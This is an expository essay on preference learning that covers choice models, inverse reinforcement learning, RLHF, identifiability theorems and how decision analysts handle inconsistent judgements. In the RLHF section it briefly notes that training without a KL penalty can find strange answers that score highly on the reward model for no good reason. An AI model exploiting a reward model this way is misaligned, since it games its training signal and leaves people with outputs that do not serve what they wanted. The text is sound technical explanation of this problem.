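It is also unclear what the noise, ε, stands for. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods from economics and machine learning, Rawat and Rust (2026) find several interpretations of the same formula. Economists usually take ε to be something the chooser knows and the observer doesn't, such as the renter's sister living near A. Every choice is then the best one for her at the time. One tradition in machine learning treats ε as error, so the renter sometimes picks the wrong flat. Another assumes that people like variety in their own behaviour,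 which Rawat and Rust find hard to justify on economic grounds. All three interpretations predict that she takes A 31% of the time, but they have different implications for whether someone who wants to help her should respect those choices or correct them.

Luce's axiom also implies that if a second flat identical to B comes up, her chance of ending up in B's building rises from a half to two-thirds, although the building is no better than before. This happens because the model assumes independent noise, whereas whatever draws her to one copy of B on a given day should also draw her to the other. Models with correlated noise avoid the problem, but they usually lack a simple formula and take much more computing. The extra flat does leave the odds between A and C unchanged, unlike in AHP, where an added option can reverse the ranking of the others.

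### Turning a click into a comparison

Websites rarely ask visitors to compare two things, so researchers infer comparisons from clicks, as Joachims did for search engines. If a listings site shows the renter C, A and B in that order and she opens only B, the learning algorithm records "B over C" and "B over A". It then fits a value function that agrees with as many such pairs as possible.

This assumes that she noticed C and A. If she had opened the flat at the top of the page and left, the method would have recorded that she preferred it to the flats below, even though she never compared them. The method also assumes that opening a listing shows a wish for the flat, but she may have opened B because the photographs were strange. Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe the resulting comparisons as noisy. Random noise averages out over many clicks, but a habit of clicking on whatever comes first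 pushes every estimate in the same direction, so more data only makes the researcher more confident in the wrong answer.

Recommender systems are often also built on the assumption that the item a person is most likely to engage with is the one they find most rewarding. This assumption can cause harm when the system optimises for engagement.

### Inferring a reward from a sequence of actions

Some choices make sense only in light of later ones. For example, a driver who sets off in the wrong direction may be heading for a motorway. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, looks for a reward function that would explain a sequence of choices. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead looks for good behaviour under a given reward function. In IRL, the researcher describes the situation as a set of states, the actions available in each state,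 and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. The reward function r(s, a) expresses how good it is to take action *a* in state *s*, and a discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards.

To do this, it needs a model of how people act on their rewards. Early methods looked for a reward under which the observed behaviour beat every alternative by a clear margin, which suits a flawless expert better than an ordinary driver. The usual choice since then has been Boltzmann rationality, also called noisy rationality:

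P(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the reward for the action plus the discounted value of what can follow from it. When β is zero, the person acts at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the best action. If there are only two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry model again, with 1/β as the noise scale.

Brian Ziebart and colleagues used a closely related model to study taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Their method starts with a guess at the weights on features of the road and calculates the routes that noisily rational drivers with those weights would take. It then compares these routes with the real ones. If real drivers cover more of their distance on motorways than the simulated drivers do, the method raises the weight on motorways, and it repeats the process until the totals match. The fitted model correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in held-out data. Google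 later applied IRL to 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and Rawat and Rust report that it improved overall route quality by 16–24%.

A model that merely reproduces drivers' past choices is simpler than one that estimates their preferences, but it may go wrong once conditions change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily that there is little record of how people behave under a lower tax. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences from their choices under the existing tax, then used the estimates to simulate other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. This forecast depends on the estimates matching the owners' actual preferences.

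### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs demonstrations, and for many tasks nobody can supply good ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead relies on people recognising the better of two attempts. In a 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues, people compared short clips of simulated robots. By 2022, researchers were using the same procedure to make language models follow instructions.

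The first step is to collect comparisons. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator, a person paid to compare or rate AI outputs, picks the better one.

Next, the developers train a reward model, usually a neural network that gives a score r(x, y) to an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. For each comparison, training reduces the loss

−log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))))],

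where y⁺ is the answer the annotator chose and y⁻ is the one she rejected. The expression in square brackets is the Bradley–Terry probability with a noise scale of 1. If two answers score 1.2 and 0.4, the reward model predicts that annotators will choose the first 69% of the time, just as the renter chooses B over A.

In the last step, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well. They usually maximise

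E[r(x, y)] − κ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and the KL term measures how far apart their answers are. The penalty is there because the reward model is most reliable on answers like those that annotators compared. Without it, training could find strange answers that score highly for no good reason.

The size of the penalty also determines how much of the disagreement in annotators' choices the trained model reproduces. Suppose the answers scoring 1.2 and 0.4 were the only two possible, and equally likely before training. With κ = 1, the trained model gives the first answer 69% of the time, which matches how often annotators preferred it. With κ = 0.1, it gives that answer more than 99.9% of the time. Annotators who chose the other answer may have made a mistake, found the two answers close, or held a settled minority view, and a single score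 per answer can't distinguish these cases.

Newer methods change parts of this procedure. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it still assumes that a reward function describes people's preferences well. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook that covers RLHF and reasoning models, discusses both rewards based on preferences and objectives based on verifiers. A verifier is a check on the answer, such as a set of tests for a computer program. Where such checks exist, developers can judge which program works without annotators, but they still need annotators to judge which of two condolence letters is more tactful.

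### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even if people are noisily rational and a researcher has unlimited data on what they do, more than one reward fits their behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always use the logarithm of each action's probability as the reward, which reproduces the behaviour perfectly without explaining it.

More generally, if a reward r fits, then so does

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s),

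where γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and h is any function of the state. To see why, leave out discounting and imagine drivers who turn left to reach a bridge. The new reward gives them five extra points for turning left and takes five away when they leave the bridge. Every complete journey has the same total as before, so the drivers behave identically. But now the city changes its one-way system, and the left turn leads somewhere else. Under the new reward, drivers keep the five points without ever paying them back, and the model predicts a rush of left turns that won't happen.

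Researchers can remove this ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every state. In a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, Lee and colleagues assumed that giving up on a story is worth exactly zero, which let them separate enjoyment of the current episode from hope for the next. However, a wrong value for the fixed action can distort the rewards of all the others without making the model fit the data any worse. Researchers can also observe the same people in two environments that work differently enough, but they may not be able to create the second environment. For example, they can't rebuild a city to see how its drivers react.

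*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel research, adds that choices reveal rewards only relative to what people knew and which options they had. If drivers avoid a bridge because they think it is closed, and the model omits that belief, the fitted reward will include a dislike of bridges.

### Wants and competence

These remedies assume that the researcher knows how rational people are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, for what she wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill and all her biases. Someone who has observed her behaviour π must look for pairs such that

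p(R) = π.

Any reward function is compatible with a person's policy π, because the planner p could be one that produces π regardless of what the person wants. If a renter always takes the flat with the shorter commute, she may like short commutes and choose well, hate them and reliably do the opposite of what she wants, or want nothing and follow a routine. Watching her in more situations doesn't show which explanation is right, since each can be extended to fit whatever she does next.

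Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann consider explanations that pair a reward R with a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any pair that fits can generate the behaviour, by applying p to R, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a program that generates the behaviour needs only a few more lines to describe a planner that always behaves this way and a reward of zero. This absurd explanation is therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward in a sensible pair also makes the program barely longer, and the new pair fits the same behaviour but describes someone who wants the exact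 opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for any programming language in which these operations are short. They also conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, even though cultures disagree about this and individuals change their minds.

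They also apply an earlier result about machines that act without knowing the true reward. Whatever such a machine does, it falls short of the best possible outcome under some reward function by at least half the largest possible shortfall. This is a worst case over all conceivable rewards, including ones that no human has, so it doesn't measure how much harm is likely.

People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. To reconcile this with the theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. An example would be that people seldom act consistently against their own interests. So the theorem allows preferences to be learned from behaviour, but only if someone supplies at least one assumption about rationality that the behaviour can't confirm.

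Treating the reward as known can work well in narrow settings. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that set the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Together with some assumptions about how a game unfolds, that was enough to infer what servers believed about their chances with each type of serve. For most people choosing a flat, there is no such obvious measure of success.

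### Testing for a bias

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related result for people who learn from experience. Suppose a diner chooses between two restaurants every night. One serves a good meal 60% of the time and the other 40%, but he remembers a fifth of all bad meals as good, so the rates seem to him to be 68% and 52%. In a town where those are the real rates, an unbiased diner with the same starting beliefs and the same way of choosing would always make the same choices with the same probabilities. If an observer sees only where people eat, no method can be relied on to tell the two diners apart better than chance.

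Confirmation bias differs because it depends on what the person already believes. A diner who is nearly sure that a restaurant is good may dismiss each bad meal as a fluke. Biechy and colleagues show that such a person can, with some probability, stay with the worse restaurant forever. They also show that an observer can detect the bias by arranging a long enough run of bad meals at the favourite restaurant. An unbiased diner gives up on it, while the biased one keeps going back. If he was confident enough to begin with, the observer can identify him from a single choice after the run, with as small an error as desired. The test can fail for biases that don't depend on beliefs. If a diner never mistakes bad meals for good ones but forgets some of the good ones, a run of bad meals affects him as it would anyone else.

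The proof shows that intervening can provide information that observation can't, though it assumes a particular rule for how people choose. A system would also need a good reason to spoil someone's dinners to learn about his preferences. An MCDA analyst can intervene less intrusively by asking questions.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Researchers choose a model of behaviour knowing that it isn't quite true, and hope that the error is harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out when an algorithm with a wrong model would still find a reward with the same best course of action as the true reward, and when that reward would rank all courses of action in the same order as the true one.

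A model that assumes perfect choices cannot account for any mistakes. The Boltzmann model still identifies the best action as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best one most often, but it gets the whole order right only if the model's sole error is in β. Suppose the renter ranks the flats B, C, A but is swayed by A's photographs, and picks B 50% of the time, A 30% and C 20%. The Boltzmann model correctly puts B first but wrongly places A above C.

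None of the standard models can guarantee finding even the best course of action if the researcher has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about what actions lead to. Suppose the renter turns down a move that costs £1,000 now and would save her £1,200 next year. A researcher who assumes she values a pound next year at 90p today would value the saving at £1,080 and conclude that her attachment to her flat is worth at least £80 to her. If she actually values that pound at 80p, the saving is worth only £960 to her, and she may have no attachment to the flat. A system that relied on the researcher's model would turn down, on her behalf, a free move that saved her £50 today. Skalse and Abate were surprised by this result, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

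Their standard is strict because it requires exactly the same best action or exactly the same order. They expect a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct results, but don't prove it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measured the size of the error instead. They found that when actions vary continuously, there is always some possible person whose behaviour differs very slightly from the model and whose inferred reward is badly wrong. However, the differences have to fall on exactly the actions in the data set, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

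Under a further condition, they proved that

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D.

The left side is the average squared error in the parameters of the reward. D measures how far the person's real behaviour is from what the model would predict given her wants, and c is a positive constant. As the model of the person improves, the guaranteed limit on the error shrinks in proportion to D. The condition, log-concavity, roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it. But in simulated grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, including tests with human players, small errors in the model didn't produce large errors in the reward.

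This is a good reason to keep improving models of human behaviour, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single true reward. Nobody can calculate D without already knowing what the person wants. The bound also covers errors in the reward, and a small error there can still have serious consequences in an environment that magnifies it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a broader theoretical study, concludes that researchers will never fully eliminate either ambiguity or misspecification outside very narrow domains.

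Using more kinds of evidence can reduce both. Researchers have extended the Boltzmann model to direct comparisons, explicit statements of a goal and ordinary language. If the renter signs for B and also says that she wants a short commute, anyone who claims that she hates short commutes has to explain her remark as well. Learning from her remark still requires assuming that people usually mean what they say, because talking is behaviour too and a sufficiently perverse planner could say anything. But that assumption is easier to defend than most assumptions about how well people plan.

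Knowing people's biases also helps. Hong and colleagues cite work showing that someone with a known type of irrationality can reveal more about her reward than a perfectly rational person would. Learning biases and preferences together, without prior knowledge of either, has proved difficult. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes a different assumption, that a person's way of acting stays fixed while the algorithm learns from it. This matters for someone like the renter, who may need a few months in B to find out what a short commute is worth to her.

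### Whether preferences are the right target

All this work assumes that the right goal is a good enough model of someone's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a number assigned to an outcome omits those reasons. Preferences also change over time and between contexts, so it is unclear which of them a system should satisfy. And a theory that people should maximise whatever they prefer provides no basis for judging which preferences are acceptable.

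They also doubt that people can always weigh their values against each other. If the renter can't compare A's low rent with B's short commute, she may choose each flat half the time, and a Bradley–Terry model will give them equal values. But a small cut in A's rent should tip her towards A if she values the flats equally, while it may leave her as torn as before if she can't compare them. The model can fit her continued indecision only by assuming more noise in her choices, so it treats a hard choice as if it were a careless one.

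Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A system in that role might decline to help with something harmful, however strongly its user preferred it, and would not need a complete ranking of everything the user might want.

A defender of preference models can reply that agreeing on what a good assistant does still requires eliciting people's judgements. People have to say which standards they favour and how to balance them when they conflict, and these judgements too may be inconsistent, badly informed or sensitive to the wording of the question. A good assistant would also have to find out what its user wants, since no general standard determines how much extra rent a ten-minute shorter commute is worth to her.

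The reply works best for narrow decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for these when people are willing to weigh their values on a single scale, as a renter comparing three flats may well be. Their objection is much stronger against using one fitted reward as the goal of a general-purpose system, which will face many choices that its users have never thought about and would not want to settle by adding up points.

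## What each approach does with inconsistent judgements

Suppose the renter compares the flats two at a time for an analyst, and says she prefers B to A and, a little later, C to B. Her answers give a consistent ranking, with C first, B second and A last. But no set of weights reproduces it, because any weighted sum that puts B above A also puts B above C.

A conflict like this can have two causes. Kadziński, Badura and Figueira (2019), in *Using a Segmenting Description approach in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding*, note that a person's judgements may be incoherent, since mood, hunger and even the weather affect them. Or the judgements may be coherent but not fit the model the analyst chose. Two conflicting answers alone don't show which cause applies.

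When no additive value function fits, Hüllermeier and Słowiński give the decision maker three options: revise an answer, continue with a slightly wrong model, or move to a richer one. The same options arise when the analyst allows only weighted sums, and they lead the renter to different flats.

### Withdrawing an answer

With thirty answers on record, it can be hard to see which ones clash. Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues (2003), in *Resolving inconsistencies among constraints on the parameters of an MCDA model*, use an integer programme to find out. Every answer is a linear constraint on the weights, and each answer *i* that came before the troublesome one gets a switch yᵢ, which is either 0 or 1:

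aᵢ · w + M yᵢ ≥ bᵢ.

Here *w* is the list of weights, aᵢ and bᵢ express the answer, and M is a very large number. The answer restricts the weights as usual when its switch is 0, but has no effect when the switch is 1, because M then outweighs the other terms. The computer keeps the newest answer and looks for the solution with the fewest switches at 1. It then excludes that solution and searches again to find the next smallest set of answers to drop.

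In a numerical example from Mousseau and colleagues, an eighth constraint contradicts the seven before it. The decision maker can resolve this by dropping constraint 8 alone, constraints 1 and 2, constraints 2 and 3, or constraints 3, 4, 5 and 6. They list the larger sets too because she might rather give up two answers she cares little about than one she is sure of. They leave the choice to her and treat the conflict as a chance for her to learn about her preferences.

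The renter has only two answers she could withdraw to make her judgements consistent with the weighted sum. If she withdraws "C over B", the weighted sum puts B first. If she withdraws "B over A", cheapness must weigh so heavily to lift C above B that A comes first and B last. Her original answers put C first and A last, so neither change puts C first, and the second puts her last choice first. An analyst who is sure of the linear model and asks her to correct herself will therefore talk her out of the flat she wants.

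Kadziński and colleagues work through an illustrative case with the same danger. A chief executive hiring a sales manager ranks five of the candidates he has interviewed. The firm has scored them on sales experience, international experience and human qualities. He considers two of them equal, although one has 26 more points for sales experience and the other has 63 more for human qualities. With fixed weights, a point for human qualities must therefore be worth about 0.4 of a point for sales experience. But he also prefers one candidate to another who scored 37 points higher on sales experience, 13 higher on international experience and only 12 lower on human qualities. Those 12 points are worth about 5 points of sales experience, so no fixed weights fit both judgements. The executive responds by removing the more experienced candidate from his ranking.

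The repair was unnecessary, because curved scales can reproduce the decision-maker's whole ranking. They do so, for instance, if sales experience above 25 points makes no difference to him and the first few points for human qualities make a large difference. That is a sensible way to judge a sales manager, and the repair removed the evidence that he might judge this way.

### Living with an error

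The analyst can also let the model miss some answers, rather than dropping them, and make the errors as small as possible. The result depends on which measure of error is minimised. Kadziński and colleagues mention minimising either the largest error or the sum of the errors.

Suppose the analyst wants the flat the renter prefers in each comparison to score at least one point higher. Minimising the largest error gives weights of 0.6 on cheapness, 0.4 on commute and 0 on size, and all three flats score 60. Minimising the sum of the errors gives weights of 0.59, 0.41 and 0, and B wins with 60.5 points to C's 60 and A's 59.5. These weights fully satisfy "B over A" but violate "C over B". The renter's answers give no reason to prefer either method, but the choice determines whether she gets a recommendation.

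Tolerating errors makes more sense while questioning is still under way. In *An incremental preference elicitation-based approach to learning potentially non-monotonic preferences*, Li, Zhang and Pedrycz (2024) ask a decision maker to sort options into ordered categories, one at a time. Each answer has two slack variables, which measure how far the model misses it from above or below. At every round, the method separates the categories as clearly as it can while keeping the total slack low, then asks about the option whose category is most uncertain. The decision maker can therefore contradict herself without stopping the session, and the analyst can use the total slack to see how serious the contradictions are.

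### Changing the model

The renter's answers fit an additive model as soon as the scales can bend. Suppose her values are as follows.

| Criterion | Value at each score |
|---|---|
| Cheapness | 0 at 40, 0.3 at 60, 0.3 at 80 |
| Commute | 0 at 30, 0.5 at 60, 0.6 at 90 |
| Size | 0 at 40, 0.1 at 50 |

A is then worth 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.4, B is worth 0 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and C is worth 0.3 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.8. These values fit both of her answers. She wants a flat that is cheap enough and close enough, and improvements beyond that matter little to her. On this reading, her answers are consistent with each other and conflict only with the assumption that every point on a scale is worth the same.

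This isn't yet evidence that the curves are right, because an additive model with scales that can bend could fit any of the six possible rankings of these three flats. The analyst has to test the curves with a question whose answer could show they are wrong, such as whether she would pay anything to move from 60 to 90 on commute. If she would pay a great deal, the curves are wrong and one of her answers may have been a slip after all.

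Curves alone can't represent some patterns of judgement. Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe models that add a bonus or a penalty for particular pairs of criteria. Such a model would suit a renter who values a spare room only if the flat is close enough for friends to visit. Li and colleagues allow value to rise and then fall along a scale, and find that this can reduce the number of conflicts but can't remove them all, especially in complex problems.

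### Answers that violate dominance

An additive model with rising scales never scores an option below one that it dominates, so changing the shape of the scales can't make the model fit a judgement that ranks the dominating option lower. Suppose the renter goes through some old listings and marks each as worth viewing or not.

| Flat | Cheapness | Short commute | Size | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
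| C | 60 | 60 | 40 | worth viewing |
| D | 70 | 70 | 50 | not worth viewing |
| E | 90 | 80 | 60 | worth viewing |
| F | 30 | 40 | 30 | not worth viewing |

D beats C on every criterion, but she would view C and not D. The rough-set approach, which Greco and colleagues adapted to such data in 2001, keeps both verdicts and limits what an analyst may conclude from them. A flat counts as *certainly* worth viewing if she accepted it and every flat that dominates it. E meets this condition, but C doesn't because she rejected D, which dominates it. A flat counts as certainly not worth viewing if she rejected it and every flat it dominates. F meets this condition, but D is in doubt because she accepted C. C and D form the boundary, and the share of examples outside it, here two out of four, measures how consistent her verdicts are.

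The analyst can then derive rules of different strength. Any new flat at least as good as E on all three criteria is certainly worth viewing. A flat that scores 65, 65 and 45 lies between C and D, and the method does not determine whether it is worth viewing.

Hüllermeier and Słowiński object to treating such conflicts as noise to clean up or average away. The renter may have hesitated, but the list of criteria may also have left out something relevant, such as D being above a nightclub. In that case, the analyst can use the boundary to look for the missing criterion, whereas averaging would only have given the result that flats like C and D are each worth viewing half the time. Under the strict method, a single careless verdict in a large data set can throw many others into doubt, so later versions accept a limited share of inconsistent examples.

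### The consistency ratio in AHP

The analytic hierarchy process measures how inconsistent a person's judgements are. Suppose the renter says that cheapness is twice as important as commute, that commute is twice as important as size, and that cheapness and size are equally important. The first two ratios imply that cheapness is four times as important as size, so her direct answer differs from that by a factor of 4.

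Saaty's measure uses the largest eigenvalue λ of her matrix. For *n* criteria, λ equals *n* if the answers are perfectly consistent, and is larger otherwise. With three criteria there is a simple equation for it, a special case of a formula in Obata and Shiraishi (2026), in *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices*. If *k* is the factor by which the direct answer differs from the implied one, then

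λ³ − 3λ² = k + 1/k − 2.

With k = 4 the right-hand side is 2.25 and λ is about 3.217. The consistency index is the excess over *n*, divided by *n* − 1:

(3.217 − 3) / 2 ≈ 0.109.

Saaty then divided this index by the average index of matrices filled in at random, which is 0.58 for three criteria. The consistency ratio is therefore about 0.19. His rule accepts ratios up to 0.1, meaning less than a tenth of the inconsistency of a random matrix, according to *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (2015), so the renter would have to review her answers. With three criteria, she passes if her direct answer differs from the implied one by a factor of no more than about 2.8. Some users apply a stricter limit of 0.05 to matrices of this size, according to *Classifying Inconsistency in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning* (2025), which lowers the factor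 to about 2.1.

Obata and Shiraishi write that the 0.1 threshold had no theoretical basis when Saaty first proposed it, and that nobody has shown that it represents the same degree of consistency for three criteria as for nine. The answer scale also causes some inconsistency. If one criterion is three times as important as a second, and the second is five times as important as a third, the first should be 15 times as important as the third, but the scale stops at 9. With four criteria, the scale allows about 24 million matrices, only 343 of which are perfectly consistent.

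Koczkodaj and Szwarc (2013) raise a more damaging objection in *On Axiomatization of Inconsistency Indicators for Pairwise Comparisons*. They consider someone who judges all criteria equally important, except that she calls one of them *x* times as important as another. They prove that however large *x* is, the index falls below any threshold once there are enough criteria. With six criteria and *x* = 6, the index is 0.081 and the ratio about 0.07, so the matrix passes. The slip matters even though it is only one of fifteen answers, because the resulting weights make the one criterion about twice as important as the other, while comparisons through the other four criteria all imply that they are equal. Koczkodaj and Szwarc would rather look for the worst-fitting set of three answers, which also helps the analyst locate the inconsistency.

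A matrix can also be perfectly consistent without being accurate, for example if someone writes down a random number for each criterion and fills in the matrix with their ratios. Comparing *n* criteria takes only *n* − 1 answers, as Koczkodaj and Szwarc point out, so inconsistency can arise only because AHP asks for more. A decision maker who gives only *n* − 1 answers can't contradict herself, but then the analyst can't catch her mistakes. Grzybowski (2015), in *New results on inconsistency indices*, therefore distinguishes between how inconsistent a matrix is, how consistent the person's judgements are, and how useful the matrix is for estimating her priorities.

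Software can make inconsistent judgements consistent automatically. Bozóki (2013), in *On reducing inconsistency of pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold*, gives programmes that bring a matrix's inconsistency below a chosen limit by changing as few entries as possible. He intends them for systems in which the decision maker reviews her matrix as she goes. Without that review, the changed matrix may not reflect her judgements. Linares (2009), in *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, had graduate students rank cars with AHP and then removed their inconsistencies automatically. Cavallo, Ishizaka and colleagues report, in *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, that most of the 18 students said the corrected rankings did not represent their preferences better. The group was small and was judging an algorithm's corrections rather than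 their own, but the result is direct evidence against the idea that a more consistent matrix must be closer to what the person wants.

### Treating the conflict as chance

Researchers in preference learning expect some noise in the data, so nobody has to decide which answer was wrong. If B is 6 points ahead of C, as under swing weighting, and the noise scale is 10, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a person will still choose C over B about 35% of the time. That answer therefore counts as mild evidence against B's lead.

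If the learner estimates a separate value for each flat, even this much tension disappears, because the order C, B, A fits both answers. The tension returns when the values have to be weighted sums. Fitted to the renter's two answers with the same noise scale, the model puts B about 8 points ahead of A and 4 points ahead of C. It recommends B and gives "C over B" a probability of 40%. If she gave the same two answers a hundred times, these estimates would not change. But she would then have chosen C over B all hundred times, when the model predicts about 40, and chance can't explain that difference. Repetition can therefore separate noise from a wrong model, provided that somebody compares the predicted frequencies with the real ones.

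The weight given to a surprising answer depends on the precision β, which is 1 divided by the noise scale. At a noise scale of 2, "C over B" has a probability of under 5%, so it is a strong reason to revise the values. At a noise scale of 30, the probability is 45%, so the answer is little reason to revise them.

Precision can also vary between people. A learner with many annotators can give each annotator *k* a separate βₖ:

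Pₖ(B over C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βₖ(v(B) − v(C)))).

With a gap of 6 points, an annotator with a β of 0.3 picks B 86% of the time, and one with a β of 0.03 picks it 54% of the time. The learner estimates each person's β from how well their answers agree with the fitted values, so careless people lose influence. Careful people with unusual tastes also lose influence, because the learner can only measure disagreement with the shared values.

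A further refinement deals with slips that have nothing to do with how close the options are, such as clicking the wrong button. If a share *e* of all answers gets reversed in this way, the probability of observing an answer becomes

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p),

where *p* is the Bradley–Terry probability. Training on the logarithm of this expression gives a noise-robust loss. Suppose the model considers an answer almost impossible, with a *p* of 0.001. The ordinary loss is then 6.9, and it grows without limit as *p* shrinks. With *e* at 0.1, the loss can't exceed 2.3, so one wild answer no longer drags the values towards it.

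### Errors that lean one way

All these corrections assume that errors are as likely to favour one option as the other. But if flattering photographs add 10 points to C's appeal whenever people compare listings, B's true lead of 6 becomes a deficit of 4, and people choose C about 60% of the time. Collecting more data doesn't correct this, just as it doesn't correct for the habit of clicking on whatever comes first.

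The robust loss makes things slightly worse. Random reversals pull every frequency towards one half, so a learner that assumes 10% of answers are reversed will correct 60% to 62.5%, further from the true figure of 35%. This correction can strengthen an apparent preference but never reverse it. To recover the right order, the learner needs information about the cause, such as comparisons without photographs or comparisons that include the photographs as a separate feature. Somebody must still decide that photographs are a distraction and not part of what people want in a flat.

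### Preferences that go in circles

Noise models also fail when a person's preferences form a cycle. Suppose a renter is choosing between three rooms at £700, £720 and £740 a month, each a little larger than the one before. A £20 difference is too small to matter to her, so she prefers the second room to the first and the third to the second. But a £40 difference does matter, so she prefers the first room to the third. No value function can represent these preferences, whatever its shape, because the first room would need a higher value than itself.

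The psychologist Amos Tversky demonstrated cycles of this kind in 1969 with gambles that differed slightly in the chance of winning and more visibly in the prize. People tended to choose the larger prize when two gambles were similar and the better chance of winning when they were very different. However, Tversky had screened volunteers and selected those who tended to behave this way. Hüllermeier and Słowiński call intransitive behaviour common in humans and animals. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues disputed that view in 2011, arguing that most of the choice data fit people whose preferences are transitive at any given moment but change from one moment to the next.

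Changing moods are hard to tell apart from preferences that form a cycle within a single mood. Suppose the renter is equally likely to be in one of three moods, in which she ranks the flats A, B, C, or B, C, A, or C, A, B. Each ranking is transitive. But over many choices she picks A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time, and C over A two-thirds of the time, so her most frequent choices form a cycle. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of those three preferences, so under changing moods the three frequencies can't add up to more than 200%. Only a total above 200% is evidence that her preferences form a cycle within a single mood.

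A Bradley–Terry model can't represent either case. If someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each with the same probability, the model gives all three options the same value and predicts 50% for every pair. The prediction is the same whether the person follows the cycle 51% of the time or always, so the model can't distinguish a completely predictable person from one who chooses at random.

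Other models do not assign each option a single value. Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe classifiers that take two options at once and predict which one the person prefers. These predictions need not be transitive. They may also change when the two options swap places, though comparing the classifier's output in both orders fixes this. In 2025, Yifan Zhang and colleagues published a more structured version for language models, which represents each answer as a vector and scores a pair by the vectors' relative position. In two dimensions, three options can be equally spaced around a circle so that each beats the next one clockwise. Each option beats the next 70% of the time if the vectors have length 1, and 97% of the time if they have length 2. The same model can also represent an ordinary ranking.

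Even when a model correctly predicts a cycle, it is hard to choose an option from it. A common way to get a ranking out of pairwise predictions is to add up each option's scores against all the others, but if the preferences in the cycle are equally strong, the options tie. ELECTRE's outranking relation can also contain cycles, and if three options outrank one another in a circle, the usual rule for picking the best ones has no solution. For language models, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023 to train towards a mixture of answers that no other answer beats more than half the time. For the three rooms, that means choosing each with a probability of one-third. This suits a chatbot, which can vary its answers, better than a renter who will sign only one lease.

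An analyst would probably ask her about the £20. If two differences that don't matter to her add up to one that does, she may decide that they mattered after all, which removes the cycle. A normative analyst could also argue that if she would pay a pound for each exchange she prefers, someone could take her through the whole cycle and back to the room she started with, three pounds poorer. But she may reply that £20 really is too little to matter to her, and that nobody will offer her such exchanges.

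### What gets lost

A noise model does not account for the reasons behind inconsistent judgements. When the renter says "C over B", the learner lowers its estimate of B's lead but does not learn that a commute score of 60 is good enough for her, the one fact that would have led it to choose C. An analyst can ask her why, but only if someone notices the conflict while she is still available to answer.

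Structured elicitation also loses information, though the loss is easier to overlook. Once the renter has withdrawn an answer, the remaining ones are consistent, and every conclusion that follows from them counts as "necessary", as if she had never wavered. A learner would have kept both answers and predicted that she might choose the other flat tomorrow. If B and C are nearly equal to her, that is worth knowing, because she could stop comparing them and take whichever is free sooner. The analyst can easily preserve this information by recording the withdrawn answer and her reason for withdrawing it. The old answer can be ignored if she misread the rent, but not if she withdrew it because the software wouldn't let her continue.

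## One decision maker or a whole population

If a renter gives contradictory answers, an analyst can ask her which one she stands by. But two renters can disagree without either making a mistake, so anyone who builds a single model of both has to decide whose answer counts.

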